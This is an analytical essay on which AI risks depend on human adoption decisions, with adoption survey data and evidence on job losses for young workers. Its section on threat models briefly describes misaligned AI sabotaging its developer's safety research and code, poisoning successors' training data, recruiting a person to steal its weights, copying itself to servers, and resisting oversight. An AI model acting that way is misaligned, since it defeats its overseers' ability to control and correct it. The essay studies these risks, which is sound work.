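# Which AI risks depend on human decisions to adopt AI, and which do not

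## What is an adoption decision, and which AI harms pass through one?

Risks from artificial intelligence (AI) differ in how much they depend on people choosing to use it. Some harms can happen only if employers, governments, armies or ordinary users use AI. Others depend only on the choice of a single attacker or of the company that built the system. Some would need no further human choice once a program is running.

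If an insurance company buys an AI system to process claims and dismisses the clerks who used to do it, a manager chose to do that and could have kept the clerks. If instead a program driven by an AI model finds a security flaw in a server, copies itself there and starts running, the server's owner may never have bought or even tried an AI product, and avoiding AI did not protect them.

The insurer made an *adoption decision*, which is a choice by a person, firm or public body to use an AI system for some purpose. The purpose is part of the decision. Most doctors surveyed by the American Medical Association reported using AI, but the computer scientists Narayanan and Kapoor point out in *A guide to understanding AI as normal technology* that this figure includes software that transcribes dictated notes. About 12% of doctors in 2024 reported asking a chatbot for a second opinion on a diagnosis,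 up from 11% the year before. Using AI to transcribe notes is a separate decision from using it to help with a diagnosis, and a mistake in the notes is a different harm from a mistake in the treatment.

### From invention to diffusion

Adoption is the third of four stages described in *AI as Normal Technology*, an essay by Narayanan and Kapoor that the Knight First Amendment Institute published in April 2025. *Invention* is the development of new AI methods, and *innovation* is the development of products and applications that use them. *Adoption* is the decision by an individual, team or firm to use such a product. *Diffusion* is the wider social process by which the share of adopters rises. Narayanan's slides for the World Bank, which have the same title, give an example of each stage in order: large language models (the kind of AI behind chatbots), an AI code editor, individuals making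 simple apps with AI, and "extreme personalization".

A company deploys an AI system when it makes the system available, and with an online product it can do that for hundreds of millions of people at once. The system diffuses only as those people decide to use it. Almost a year after OpenAI added "thinking" models (which work through intermediate steps before they answer) to ChatGPT, fewer than 1% of users used them on any given day, according to Narayanan and Kapoor's guide.

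Narayanan and Kapoor base a claim about safety on this sequence. They argue that because risks materialise "when AI is deployed, not when it is developed", people and institutions have many chances to intervene along the way, and slow diffusion limits how fast harm can grow. This describes the case of the insurance clerks well but the case of the server poorly, because the server's owner deployed no AI.

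### A test for gates

To find out which harms the claim covers, we need a *threat model* of each one, which is a step-by-step account of how the harm could come about. In computer security, the term usually implies an attacker. Some AI risks have no clear threat actor, so Chin (2025) prefers "risk pathway modeling" in *Dimensional Characterization and Pathway Modeling for Catastrophic AI Risks*. To compare harms that have an attacker with harms that don't, we need the broader definition.

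Such an account includes more human choices for some AI systems than for others. If a chatbot drafts an email, a person still decides whether to send it. An *agent* is an AI system that uses software tools to act over many steps, with little or no human approval of each step, so people no longer make most of those small decisions. *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026), which more than 100 independent experts helped to guide, gives creating files, acting on the web and delegating tasks to other agents as examples of what agents do.

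How the developer releases a model also changes the count. Anyone can download the parameters (the numbers learned in training) of an *open-weight model* and run it on suitable hardware. The developer decides once to release the parameters and cannot undo the release. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (Bengio, Kankanhalli and colleagues, 2026) warns that the risks then spread internationally and irreversibly, and that users can remove the safeguards fairly easily.

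*Internal deployment*, by contrast, is a developer's use of a model within the company, before or without public release. Writers usually count only systems available exclusively to the organisation that develops them. In *What Should Frontier AI Developers Disclose About Internal Deployments?*, Charnock, Mehta Moreno and colleagues (2026) use a broader definition that includes any model that does "privileged tasks" inside the laboratory, such as AI research, generating training data or maintaining core infrastructure, even if outsiders can use the same model. Otherwise, they argue, a model that does safety-critical work in-house would be overlooked merely because it was also on sale. The choice of definition makes little difference when counting decisions, because under both the company alone decides what the model may access on its own computers.

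A *gate* is a human decision that could go either way, but must go a particular way for a harm to happen. Many gates, but not all, are adoption decisions. For example, when a laboratory supplier checks an order for synthetic DNA, the decision whether to ship it is a gate against biological weapons, even though the supplier isn't adopting any AI.

To sort a threat model by its gates, an analyst assumes the capability already exists and lists each human choice that stands between it and the harm. If the analysis started earlier, the developer's choice to train the model would be a gate for every AI harm, so it would not help tell harms apart. For each choice, the analyst asks who makes it, whether that person could refuse, and whether the harm would still happen if most people refused.

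For the clerks, the list includes the manager's choices to buy the system and to dismiss staff instead of moving them to other work. Managers can refuse to do either, and if most employers refused, most clerks would keep their jobs. This is a *broad-adoption pathway*, meaning that the harm grows with the number of people or organisations that choose to use AI.

Suppose instead that someone wants to make a biological weapon with advice from an open-weight model. This harm, too, depends on a person choosing to use AI. But even if 999,999 people out of a million would never do this, the one who would is enough. A *single-actor pathway* needs only one person, group or state to choose to use AI, so widespread reluctance gives little protection.

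Charnock and colleagues describe a case with no outside user. A model that does AI research inside a laboratory could, if compromised or misaligned (pursuing aims its developers did not intend), distort safety research, slip exploitable flaws into code, or poison the training data of its successors. This is a *developer-only pathway*, meaning that the company that builds and runs the model makes all the decisions. It chooses whether to run the model, how much access to give it, and how much of its work a human will review.

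In a *self-spreading pathway*, a system reaches new machines or agents with no further human decision. Somebody started the program, and the owner of the server connected it to the internet and may have put off a security update, but neither of the owner's choices was a choice to use AI. Only experiments can show whether AI systems can really spread this way. The test for an adoption decision only settles how to classify the harm if they do.

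| Kind of pathway | Whose choice is still needed | Would refusal by most people prevent the harm? | Example |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Broad-adoption | Many employers, public bodies or users | Largely, and partial refusal would reduce it | Firms across an industry replace their clerks with AI |
| Single-actor | One person, group or state that chooses to use AI | No, one exception is enough | A group uses an open-weight model to help make a biological weapon |
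| Developer-only | The company that builds and runs the model | No, the public has nothing to refuse | A model used in-house corrupts the training data of its successor |
| Self-spreading | Nobody's, once the program is running | No | A program copies itself to a server whose owner never chose AI |

The four kinds are a tool for analysis, not an established taxonomy. They classify threat models rather than technologies, so a single technology can appear in all four. For example, the same agent software might replace a clerk, help an attacker, sabotage its developer's code and copy itself to a stranger's computer.

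Sorting harms this way is useful because an adoption decision is a point where somebody could stop the harm. *Nonproliferation* means limiting who can obtain dangerous AI capabilities, to keep them from the few people who would choose to use them. *Resilience* is the capacity of society and its systems to withstand, contain and recover from harm. Society depends on it when nobody faced an adoption decision or the decision did not stop the harm. The Singapore Consensus of 2026 added societal resilience to its research priorities as a separate pillar, because growing numbers of misuse incidents and malfunctions had shown that prevention alone was not enough.

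### Where the kinds mix

A single actor can cause harm without being malicious. *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (Shah, Irpan and colleagues, 2025), a paper from Google DeepMind, gives the hypothetical example of an AI agent that runs a power grid. The agent does not know that a transmission line needs maintenance, overloads it and causes a blackout. One utility's decision to adopt AI was enough for this to happen, and customers could not have prevented it by refusing to use AI themselves. By the test above, this is a single-actor pathway, even though it is an accident and not a crime like the bioweapon.

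A harm can also depend heavily on adoption and yet leave no adoption decision to refuse at the time it happens. In the "flash crash" of 2010, trading algorithms from many companies interacted and wiped more than a trillion dollars off the US stock market within minutes, before people stepped in and reversed the damage. Each firm had decided to use its algorithm well beforehand, so the crash needed no further consent from anyone, only the machines that were already trading. The AI equivalent of those machines is the *installed base*, the machines and AI agents already in use because of earlier adoption decisions.

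The flash crash example comes from *TASRA* (Critch and Russell, 2023), which also includes a longer, fictional story in which the gates disappear one after another. Companies buy software that advises their managers, and the managers find that it can do most of their jobs. At this point thousands of managers hold a gate, and general refusal would stop the process. But firms that insist on human workers cannot match the prices of automated rivals. In time a group of automated companies in materials, construction, freight and manufacturing trade mostly with each other, until this "production web" needs nothing from outside. By the time everyone agrees that the companies are using up farmland, drinking water and oxygen, their facilities are too well protected, and too necessary for basic needs, to switch off, so nobody holds a working gate.

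Sienicki and Sienicki (2026), in *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?*, stress, however, that delegating decisions to AI does not permanently disempower people while they keep effective decision rights, can replace the system, and have institutions able to revise the arrangement. An adoption decision that people can reverse therefore remains a gate after they have made it.

Other threat models change from one kind of pathway to another partway through. Shah and colleagues give the example of a misaligned AI system that recruits a malicious person to help copy its weights out of the developer's computers. This starts as a developer-only pathway but then depends on one outsider's choice. If the stolen copy then replicated without help, it would become a self-spreading pathway. For such cases, Shah and colleagues recommend combining the safeguards for each component. Their categories differ from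 the ones used here, but the advice still applies.

### How published taxonomies sort AI risks

AI risks can also be sorted in other ways. In *The AI Risk Repository*, Slattery, Saeri and colleagues (2024) collect 1,725 risks from 74 existing frameworks in a database that they keep updating. They classify each risk by whether a human or an AI system causes it, whether the outcome is intentional, and whether it occurs before or after deployment. Of the risks they could code, existing frameworks attribute 42% to AI systems and 38% to human decisions. The rest arise from interaction between the two or have no clear source. About 62% occur after deployment and only 13% before it. Slattery and colleagues think this imbalance could hide threats from development itself.

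Their categories are useful for finding such gaps, but they don't separate harms by how many people must take part. Slattery and colleagues define an intentional harm as an expected outcome of pursuing a goal. By that definition, an attacker who uses AI to design a weapon and ten thousand employers who use it to cut their payrolls both cause harm intentionally and after deployment. The two harms are classified the same way, although the first needs one willing person and the second needs most of an industry. They acknowledge a related weakness, that assigning each risk to a human or an AI source simplifies harms that come from the two together.

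Shah and colleagues sort AI risks mainly by who has bad intent. Misuse involves a hostile user, misalignment involves a hostile AI system, and mistakes involve no adversary. They add a group of "structural" risks, which changing one person's behaviour, one system's alignment or one system's safety controls would not have prevented. This definition includes a refusal test, and it covers many of the harms that come under broad adoption. But because the test applies to only one person, it does not distinguish harms that many people could prevent by refusing from harms that nobody could.

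AI risks can also be sorted by speed. *Two Types of AI Existential Risk* (2024) contrasts a decisive catastrophe, which is a sudden and overwhelming event, with an accumulative one, in which smaller social and ethical risks build up until they pass a critical threshold. Sudden harms can also depend on adoption. The flash crash took only minutes, but it depended on choices by many firms.

The closest published distinction to one based on adoption is between "passive" and "active" loss of control over AI. The first *International AI Safety Report* (2025) described loss of control as passive when people delegate important decisions to AI systems that are too opaque, complex or fast for meaningful oversight, and as active when the systems behave in ways that undermine human control. The 2026 edition's glossary includes broad adoption in its definition of the passive version, which therefore passes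 through many adoption decisions by definition. *Assessing the Empirical Evidence for Loss of Control from Agentic General-Purpose AI* (2026) names competitive pressure and strong trust as reasons why people delegate. Active loss of control need not pass through customers' adoption decisions, because an AI system could resist oversight inside its developer's data centre as well as in the hands of thousands of customers who chose to install it.

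Critch and Russell come closest to the test for gates. The first question in their decision tree is whether one unified group is accountable for creating the technology. If so, the next questions are whether its members expected a major impact, whether they expected harm, whether they intended it, and whether they act for a state. The answers sort risks into six types, from diffusion of responsibility to weaponisation by governments. Most of the branches concern the creators' intentions, so the tree is better for assigning blame to a maker than for judging whether it would help if a bystander declined the product. Critch and Russell also warn that a taxonomy can be exhaustive but uninformative, such as one that divides AI risks by whether the day of the month is a prime number. To be worthwhile, any taxonomy, including one based on gates, should reveal new risks or point to useful interventions.

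### Who decides and who suffers the harm

When a harm depends on an adoption decision, the people who suffer it are often not the ones who made the decision. The clerks did not choose the software that replaced them. In another of Critch and Russell's stories, employers start screening applicants with an algorithm that predicts who is likely to be arrested. Innocent people who resemble past offenders cannot find work, and some turn to theft. The police, using the same algorithm, then investigate the unemployed more closely, and the new arrests feed back into the predictions. Every step depends on employers and police who could have declined to use the algorithm, but the applicants had no say in that decision.

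At the other end, the harm falls on the person who decided to use the AI. Narayanan and Kapoor mention that flattering chatbots seem to have damaged some users' mental health, a danger that surprised most observers. These users had chosen to talk to the chatbot but had hardly agreed to be harmed, so an adoption decision is weak evidence of consent even when the decision-maker is also the victim.

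Published frameworks do account for third parties. Chin's seven dimensions include "reach", which classes a risk as internalised if its consequences fall mostly on those directly involved in the chain of activity, and externalised if they spill over to others. Yet Chin rates chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear attacks as internalised. That rating implies that people who breathe in a released pathogen are part of the chain of activity, although they chose nothing. Reach therefore tracks how close people are to a harm rather than whether they had a say in it.

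The gap affects safety, because whoever can refuse adoption may have little reason to do so. *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (Saeri, Graham and colleagues, 2026) reports a three-round survey of 272 experts on 24 risks, in which the experts could see one another's reasoning and revise their ratings. The panel judged AI users and the general public the most vulnerable, and gave the most responsibility for dealing with the risks to the developers of general-purpose AI, governments, regulators and standards bodies. The paper describes this mismatch as a form of moral hazard, in which those who could prevent a loss are not the ones who bear it. These are expert judgements, not measurements, but the incentive is easy to see in the hiring story, where the employer saves time on every application and the harm falls on the people it turns away. The incentive is different for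 a developer whose own model sabotages its code, because the company that made the decision is also likely to be the first to suffer from it.

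## Why would slow adoption limit some harms and not others?

A harm that depends on many people adopting AI can grow only as fast as they adopt it. In *AI as Normal Technology*, Narayanan and Kapoor predict that AI will take decades to transform the economy, as electricity, computers and the internet did. Their argument is about the delay between a new ability and a change in how people work, and they don't claim that AI is unimportant or that its abilities will stop improving.

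Companies first have to turn a model into a product that works reliably. AlphaZero, a game-playing program, learned to beat any human at chess by playing against itself for a few hours. Self-driving cars improved in a similar way, because better software let them drive in more realistic conditions and collect better data. But this took more than two decades, because each round had to be safe enough for real roads. Developers also struggle to learn how organisations work, because nobody has written much of it down. They may have to learn it separately in each industry, and sometimes in each firm.

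Customers then have to change how they work. Narayanan and Kapoor's main precedent is electrification, which the economic historian Paul David studied. For nearly 40 years after Edison opened his first central generating station, electricity had little effect on measured productivity. The gains came once factory owners had rearranged their buildings around production lines and changed how they organised, hired and trained workers.

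Where mistakes are dangerous, regulators may also have to approve the use of AI. The US Food and Drug Administration supervises medical devices, for example, and the EU's AI Act sets strict requirements for high-risk uses.

A better model does not by itself remove any of these delays, so Narayanan and Kapoor think their argument would hold even if research sped up enormously. But in a later conference talk, *What will be left for us to work on?*, Narayanan (2026) defended the framework "unless and until" there is some discontinuity, such as AI that improves itself.

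### Evidence from high-stakes decisions

The best evidence for slow adoption comes from fields where a wrong decision can do serious harm. In earlier work, Narayanan, Kapoor and their co-authors listed about 50 ways institutions use software to predict what will happen to individuals and make decisions about them. For example, courts predict whether a defendant will reoffend, and child protection agencies predict whether a child is at risk. Most of the systems relied on decades-old statistical techniques, usually regression on a few hand-picked variables. Few used more complex machine learning, and none used transformers, the design behind today's language models. Narayanan and Kapoor conclude that adoption in these fields lags decades behind invention, and that safety is a major reason, because complicated models are hard to test for every situation in which they will be used.

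The health software company Epic made a tool to predict sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. The tool seemed accurate in internal tests, but in hospitals it missed two thirds of sepsis cases and overwhelmed doctors with false alerts.

This evidence supports the claim that cautious institutions are slow to take up new methods, but it gives less support to the idea that slowness prevents harm. Narayanan and Kapoor acknowledge that predictive systems have proliferated even though they use old statistical methods, so people can still be harmed by bad predictions. The sepsis tool was already in use in hospitals when it performed so badly. Its failure gave other hospitals a reason to be careful, but only after the first patients had been exposed to it.

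Caution also depends on people being able to trace harm to its cause, which they usually can in the car industry. Narayanan and Kapoor point out that Cruise, which put self-driving cars on the road more aggressively than Waymo, lost its licence and fell behind. But researchers still disagree about which harms come from the algorithms that choose what people see on social media. TikTok's success pushed its competitors to rely on these algorithms more heavily, and regulators were slow to respond. Narayanan and Kapoor therefore treat the speed of adoption as something to keep measuring, because regulators might not be able to step in until too late if adoption became very fast in consequential work.

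### Attackers can skip the slow steps

The delays that slow down an insurance company's adoption of AI are all short or absent for a criminal who wants to use AI to write emails that trick people into giving up their passwords. An unreliable product is good enough, because the criminal loses almost nothing when an email fails, and the next one may work. Only one person has to change how they work, and nobody has to ask a regulator for permission.

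In a 2026 reply to the journalist Derek Thompson, published by the Knight First Amendment Institute, Narayanan and Kapoor accept that an attacker can cause harm without going through slow organisational adoption. Their case for optimism about misuse rests instead on the *offence-defence balance* (whether attackers or defenders gain more from a new capability) and on how well society prepares.

Kapoor and Narayanan draw on the history of computer security. For years, attackers and defenders have both had free access to automated tools that find software flaws faster than any unaided person could. Defenders benefited more, partly because they had deeper access to the systems they were testing. But when self-spreading computer worms first appeared, attackers gained so large an advantage that 15-year-olds could take down major shopping sites and search engines. Kapoor and Narayanan think AI could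 give attackers the advantage again, and that schools, hospitals, power grids and small government agencies are at real risk.

Slow adoption might even make this problem worse. A hospital that wants to use AI to find flaws in its own network has to pay for the tools, fit them to old equipment and train its staff, while the attacker does none of this. So the slow adoption that protects a clerk's job can also leave a hospital exposed. Kapoor and Narayanan would rather governments fund defences for such places than restrict models. Biological attacks involve slow steps, such as buying materials and acquiring laboratory skills, but these delay the attacker regardless of how many businesses use AI.

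The arguments about jobs and misuse are separate, so a reader can accept one and reject the other. Narayanan and Kapoor said so in *A guide to understanding AI as normal technology*, and eight months later Thompson took a position like this. In *The Big Question Lurking Beneath the AI Debate*, Thompson (2026) called their original essay one of the best and wisest pieces of writing about AI, and agreed that average economic growth and low unemployment fit its predictions. But he also asked what would follow if the essay was wrong and AI began to improve itself. According to Kapoor and Narayanan's reply, he is far more pessimistic about cyber and biological risks. He expects AI to become dangerous quickly in many fields because it develops abilities that even its developers do not foresee, and he thinks this could justify extraordinary government action.

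Thompson argues that the most urgent disputes about AI policy are really disagreements about whether AI is a normal technology. That explains much of the hostility between the camps, but the question may not have a single answer. Payroll departments could adopt AI as slowly as factories adopted electricity, and AI could still give one attacker a sudden advantage.

### Do people wait for their institutions?

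In *AI As Profoundly Abnormal Technology*, the AI Futures Project disputes the claim that adoption will be slow. The forecasting group, which also produced *AI 2027*, a scenario in which AI advances very rapidly, argues that Narayanan and Kapoor drew their evidence from the most cautious institutions and from an older kind of AI. When a hospital bought a sepsis predictor, its medical director sat through long meetings, paid the supplier millions of dollars, hired specialists to install the software and sent doctors for training. A doctor who wants a chatbot's opinion only has to type in a treatment plan and ask whether anything is missing.

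The group cites a study in which 76% of doctors used ChatGPT for clinical decisions, and another in which the share of legal professionals using AI rose from 19% to 79% in one year. It also cites press reports that US officials may have used a chatbot to calculate tariffs in 2025, which the government denied. The group thinks some people will always adopt AI aggressively, and that the most aggressive will determine the speed of adoption. One of its examples is the chatbot Grok, which called itself "MechaHitler" after its owner released an untested update. The owner briefly took it down, then restored it, and millions of people kept asking it factual questions.

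The figure for doctors is hard to reconcile with the 12% whom the American Medical Association found asking chatbots for second opinions. Surveys differ in whom they ask and what they count as a clinical decision, so neither number is enough to establish how much doctors depend on the answers. But a doctor can start using a chatbot without a purchasing committee's approval, and Narayanan and Kapoor's 50 systems provide no evidence about that kind of use.

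### What the adoption data show

More recent surveys let us compare how much individuals and organisations use AI. Most of the figures on individuals come from the Real-Time Population Survey, a quarterly survey of US adults aged 18 to 64. Equitable Growth's *What Work Does Generative AI Do?* (2026) uses it to measure how many people use AI and for which tasks, and FRED Blog's *Does generative AI save time at work?* uses it to measure hours.

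The main source on business use of AI is a US Census Bureau survey of whether firms used AI in the past two weeks. Kent Applied's *Healthcare's AI use, every two weeks* compiles the results by industry, and Willison's *The U.S. Census Bureau and “Super Intelligence”* (2026) breaks them down by firm size. The payments company Ramp counts the firms in its data that pay for an AI product, and FRED Blog's *Which businesses are using AI technology?* (2026) reports Ramp's results.

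| Measure of AI use in the US | Figure in 2026 | Source |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Adults who use generative AI | 62% in May | Equitable Growth |
| Workers who use it for their jobs | 45% in May | Equitable Growth |
| Businesses in Ramp's data that pay for AI | More than half in September | FRED Blog |
| Firms with at least 250 employees that used AI in the past two weeks | 40.7%, average of six surveys to October | Willison |
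| All firms that used AI in the past two weeks | 24.6% in late September and early October | Kent Applied |
| Work hours in which people used generative AI | 6.3% in the second quarter | FRED Blog |
| Work hours that generative AI saved | 2.2% in the second quarter | FRED Blog |
| Job tasks for which more than half of the workers who do them use AI | Fewer than 3% | Equitable Growth |

In surveys, many people use AI but few use it for much of their work. In 2025, Narayanan and Kapoor cited a survey from August 2024 in which 40% of adults used generative AI but only 0.5% to 3.5% of work hours involved it. Both shares have grown since, but more than nine tenths of working time still doesn't involve AI. *Firm Data on AI* (Yotzov, Barrero and colleagues, 2026), an international survey of nearly 6,000 executives, found that 69% of firms used AI. The executives themselves used it for an average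 of only 1.5 hours a week, and nine in ten reported no effect on employment or productivity over the previous three years.

Rewording a survey question can change measured AI adoption as much as a year of growth does. Until November 2025, the Census Bureau asked whether firms used AI to produce goods or services, and about 12% of the largest firms said yes that September. It then asked about use in any business function, and by February about 30% said yes. Because the question changed, that jump is poor evidence of how quickly firms were adopting AI. The figures since the change are comparable with one another, and they show the share of large firms using AI rising by about ten percentage points in eight months.

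The AI Futures Project is probably right that some of this use bypasses employers. The trade publication TechInformed reported that about 41% of workers used generative AI for work in late 2025. *The Microstructure of AI Diffusion*, a paper based on the Census survey, found that firms that reported using AI in at least one function employed only 32% of workers at around the same time. Even if every employee of those firms had used AI, about 9% of workers would have been using it at firms that reported none.

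This calculation is only suggestive, because the surveys cover different people and periods. The Atlanta Fed, using a third survey, estimated that firms that had adopted AI employed 78% of the labour force. One of the Federal Reserve's explanations for such gaps is that some respondents know more than others. A manager answering for a firm may not know whether its staff use AI.

Employers still have a lot of influence over whether workers use AI. *Mind the Gap* (Bick, Blandin and colleagues, 2026) compared workers and firms in the United States and Europe, and found that adoption was closely linked to whether firms actively encouraged it. Firms' plans have also predicted adoption fairly well. About 9% said at the start of 2025 that they planned to use AI within six months, and the Federal Reserve (2026) found that adoption at the end of June was in line with this. When organisations adopt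 AI at this speed, regulators and workers get some warning.

Data on the tasks workers use AI for partly support both sides. Researchers often predict how many workers in an occupation will use AI from how suitable the occupation is for it. For medical secretaries and administrative assistants, a common prediction was 61%, but Equitable Growth reports that only 16.8% did. Use was also lower than predicted for prescribing treatments and for checking documents for accuracy and compliance, where privacy rules and the consequences of errors matter most, as Narayanan and Kapoor would expect. But use was higher than predicted for researching laws and legal precedents, and workers who could decide how to do their jobs often found uses that researchers hadn't predicted. This fits the AI Futures Project's account of professionals who don't wait for permission.

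### Access, habits and defaults

Narayanan and Kapoor respond to claims of rapid adoption by distinguishing deployment from diffusion. They note in their guide that ChatGPT reached 100 million users in about two months but had apparently reached only 200 million a year later. Curious people had tried it at once, and the rest took longer. Narayanan and Kapoor also expect professional rules to limit how doctors use a chatbot's answers, since a doctor who follows its bad advice can still face a malpractice claim. Equitable Growth's data support the idea of a learning curve, because workers who had used generative AI for at least six months used it for more of their tasks.

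However, slow adoption limits harm only while people still have to decide to use AI, and developers can speed up adoption by removing that decision. According to the guide, few people used ChatGPT's "thinking" models until OpenAI released GPT-5, which switched between models automatically. Use then rose dramatically, although users had made no new decision. Software companies can do the same by adding AI features to programs that offices already use. Ramp's figures exclude such features.

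The AI Futures Project also doubts that hours are the right measure. If an official did ask a chatbot how to set tariffs, a single session would have been enough to affect world trade, yet it would barely have shown up in a survey of working time. This objection is sound when one person can decide for everyone else, but it is much weaker when firms replace clerks, because AI has to do many hours of work to do a clerk's job.

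### Which harms depend on the average user

The most aggressive adopters matter more than the average for some kinds of harm but not for others. The number of clerks who lose their jobs depends on what most employers do, and a few enthusiastic firms change the total only slightly unless competition forces the others to follow. Figures on average use are therefore good evidence about job losses, and so far they support Narayanan and Kapoor. They are weaker evidence about harms that a single person could cause, because a survey of thousands of workers could correctly find that hardly anyone uses AI for dangerous work and still miss the one person who does.

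The AI Futures Project bases most of its case on adoption by AI laboratories, governments and armed forces. Laboratories face few of the delays that slow adoption in hospitals, because they know their own models well and can use them before anyone else. Narayanan and Kapoor leave military AI out of their analysis because so much of it is classified, which means their evidence can't show whether armies will adopt AI as slowly as hospitals do.

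Evidence of slow diffusion bears only on harms that require broad adoption. If next year's surveys found that AI use at work had halved, clerks would have less to fear. But an attacker with an open-weight model could do as much damage as before, a laboratory could still give its newest model access to its own code, and a program able to copy itself would still find unpatched servers. Narayanan and Kapoor's current plans for safety research do not rely on slow adoption either. In *The missing quadrant in responses to AI* (November 2026), Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan wrote that they expect very capable models to remain widely available, and gave this as their reason for working on defences beyond the models themselves.

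## How does job loss depend on employers' choices?

Even when an AI model can do a clerk's work, the clerk loses the job only if an employer buys the model, gives it some of the work and decides that the office needs fewer people. Job loss is the clearest example of a broad-adoption pathway. It also has the most data, because governments, payroll companies and AI developers each record part of it.

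### Who decides at each step

A developer first decides to build and sell a model that can do some of the tasks in a job. Economists call such tasks *exposed*. *Young Workers in Jobs Exposed to Generative Artificial Intelligence* (Meng and Chen, 2026) describes a widely used score for exposure. A task counts fully if a language model could at least halve the time it takes, and counts half if that would require extra software.

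These scores measure what AI could do, and people use it for much less. *A New Look at AI's Impact on Jobs* (Kharazian, Simon and Stevens, 2026) cites research based on conversations with Claude, Anthropic's chatbot. In that research, AI could in theory help with 94% of tasks in computing and mathematical jobs, but only 33% showed meaningful use. The data cover only Claude, so they exclude people who use other chatbots for the same tasks.

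An insurance company's managers, for example, choose whether to buy an AI claims system and what to do with the hours it saves. They could have clerks check more claims for fraud or answer customers sooner, or they could employ fewer clerks. If they want fewer, they can dismiss some or leave posts empty when clerks quit.

Customers also have some influence on how many clerks the company needs. If cheaper processing lowers premiums and people buy more insurance, the company may need to rehire some of its clerks. It may also need people for new work, such as checking what the system produces.

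### A worked example

Some invented numbers show how these decisions combine. Suppose an industry has 1,000,000 jobs, and AI could do 40% of the working hours. Employers with 20% of the jobs adopt it, and they cut half of the hours they save, using the other half for different work. The loss is:

1,000,000 × 0.40 × 0.20 × 0.50 = 40,000 jobs' worth of work

Job loss from AI is proportional to the number of employers who adopt it, so if none do, no jobs are lost, however capable the model is. Risks that depend on broad adoption typically scale this way, unlike the risk of an attack that needs only one willing person.

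| Case | Hours AI could do | Employers adopting | Saved hours cut | Jobs' worth of work lost |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Starting case | 40% | 20% | 50% | 40,000 |
| Twice as many employers adopt | 40% | 40% | 50% | 80,000 |
| Employers find other work for most of the saved time | 40% | 20% | 25% | 20,000 |
| A new model can do every task | 100% | 20% | 50% | 100,000 |

The example treats all employers as the same size, but large firms are more likely to adopt AI. Around the start of 2026, the 18% of US firms that used AI employed 32% of workers. If adopting firms employed 32% of workers instead of 20%, the job loss in the starting case would be 64,000.

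The example also leaves out new demand. The adopting employers began with 200,000 jobs and now need only 160,000 to produce the same amount. If their sales grew by 25%, they would need 200,000 again. But if they won those sales from competitors that had never adopted AI, the job losses would happen at those competitors instead.

### What employers report

The main official evidence on US employers' decisions comes from the Census Bureau's business survey. The bureau's *Large Firms With at Least 20 Employees Biggest AI Users* (2026) reported that 17% to 20% of firms used AI between December 2025 and early May 2026, before the share rose to almost 25% by October.

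Few of these firms had cut jobs because of AI. The Census Bureau added detailed questions about AI to the survey from November 2025 to February 2026, and *The Microstructure of AI Diffusion* analyses the answers of about 117,000 businesses. Two thirds of the firms that used AI did so only to help workers with their tasks. Among firms that had used AI to replace any tasks, 71% had replaced only a small number. Only 2% of firms reported an AI-related decrease in employment. However, only about one in ten businesses responded, and a manager who never advertised a post may not have counted that as a decrease.

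Firms were more likely to report job cuts if they used AI in many parts of the business or had invested more in implementing it. After controlling for this, the researchers found no significant link between job cuts and the number of tasks workers used AI for. This is only a correlation, but it suggests that jobs depend more on whether managers reorganise the business than on whether staff use chatbots.

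More recent data come from Challenger, Gray & Christmas, a company that helps dismissed workers find new jobs and counts the job cuts that US employers announce. Employers announced 75,321 cuts in November, 71% more than in October (Blumenfeld, 2026, *Challenger Report*). Insurers announced 5,711 of them, their highest monthly figure on record. But the total for the first 11 months of the year was 41% lower than in the same period of 2025.

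Employers attributed 28% of November's cuts to AI, according to Inland News Today's *November layoffs highest in years, report says* (2026). For January to November, the share was 21%, or 142,393 jobs, according to *11月AI裁员暴增16倍 非科技企业重组潮来临* from the Chinese financial news site 中财网 (2026). These figures show what employers say about their plans. Investors may prefer to hear that a company is automating rather than that its sales are weak, and some plans take years: Procter & Gamble intends to cut its product-supply workforce by 20% to 30% by 2030. November's AI figure was more than 16 times October's, so a few large announcements can change the monthly count sharply.

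### Fewer jobs for young workers

The strongest sign of harm comes from payroll records. Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen (2026), in *Canaries in the Coal Mine?*, tracked between 3.5 and 5 million employees a month at a fixed set of US firms that use ADP for payroll. They sorted occupations into five groups by exposure to AI. From November 2022, when ChatGPT came out, to June 2026, employment of people aged 22 to 25 fell by about 11% in the two most exposed groups and grew by about 10% in the other three. Employment of young workers in the most exposed occupations was therefore 19% lower than if it had kept pace with the other groups, up from a 15% shortfall in July 2025.

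Experienced workers had no comparable gap, and total employment at these firms rose by about 6%. The gap among young workers came from weaker hiring rather than more dismissals, and departures fell in both exposed and unexposed occupations.

Brynjolfsson and colleagues also used Anthropic's data to separate occupations in which people mostly have Claude do tasks for them from those in which they mostly have it help them. Young workers' employment fell in occupations where having Claude do the task was common. A typical difference between occupations in this kind of use (one standard deviation) was associated with a fall of about 10%. Older workers' employment fell little or not at all. This pattern is the study's best evidence that AI is involved, because rising interest rates or remote work would not obviously produce it.

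Brynjolfsson and colleagues discuss weaknesses in their study. Exposed occupations employ more graduates, and when the researchers adjusted for this, the gap between the most and least exposed fifths of occupations fell from 18% to 9%. They argue that the adjustment may remove part of AI's real effect, since AI is good at the kind of knowledge people learn from textbooks. Exposed occupations had also boomed during the pandemic, and about 13 points of their 30-point relative decline since mid-2020 reversed that boom. In a national survey, the gap that opened between 2022 and 2024 was about 2 points, compared with 13 in the payroll data.

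Iscenko and Curto Millet (2026), in *Looking for the Ladder*, reject the AI explanation because of when job advertisements began to fall. According to Brookings' *Research on AI and the labor market is still in the first inning*, they found that advertisements fell more in exposed occupations, but that the fall began in 2022, too early for ChatGPT to have caused it. Interest rates rose sharply that year. Brynjolfsson and colleagues reply that adjusting for each occupation's sensitivity to interest rates barely changes their estimate, and that the gap kept widening long after rates peaked. But they concede that they measured sensitivity using earlier rate changes that mostly affected the production of goods, so the measure may fit office work poorly.

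Meng and Chen checked the pattern against public records that go back further. They compared young workers in exposed industries with young workers elsewhere, then subtracted the same difference for older workers. The relative decline was about 16% in the recent period, compared with about 15% after the 2001 recession and 18% after the 2008–09 recession, when there was no generative AI. In those downturns, older workers in exposed industries also lost jobs, which does not seem to have happened this time. Meng and Chen conclude that young people probably do have less access to exposed jobs, but that such data are not enough to attribute this to AI. In a separate household survey, they found a relative decline of 12% or 2%, depending on the averaging method.

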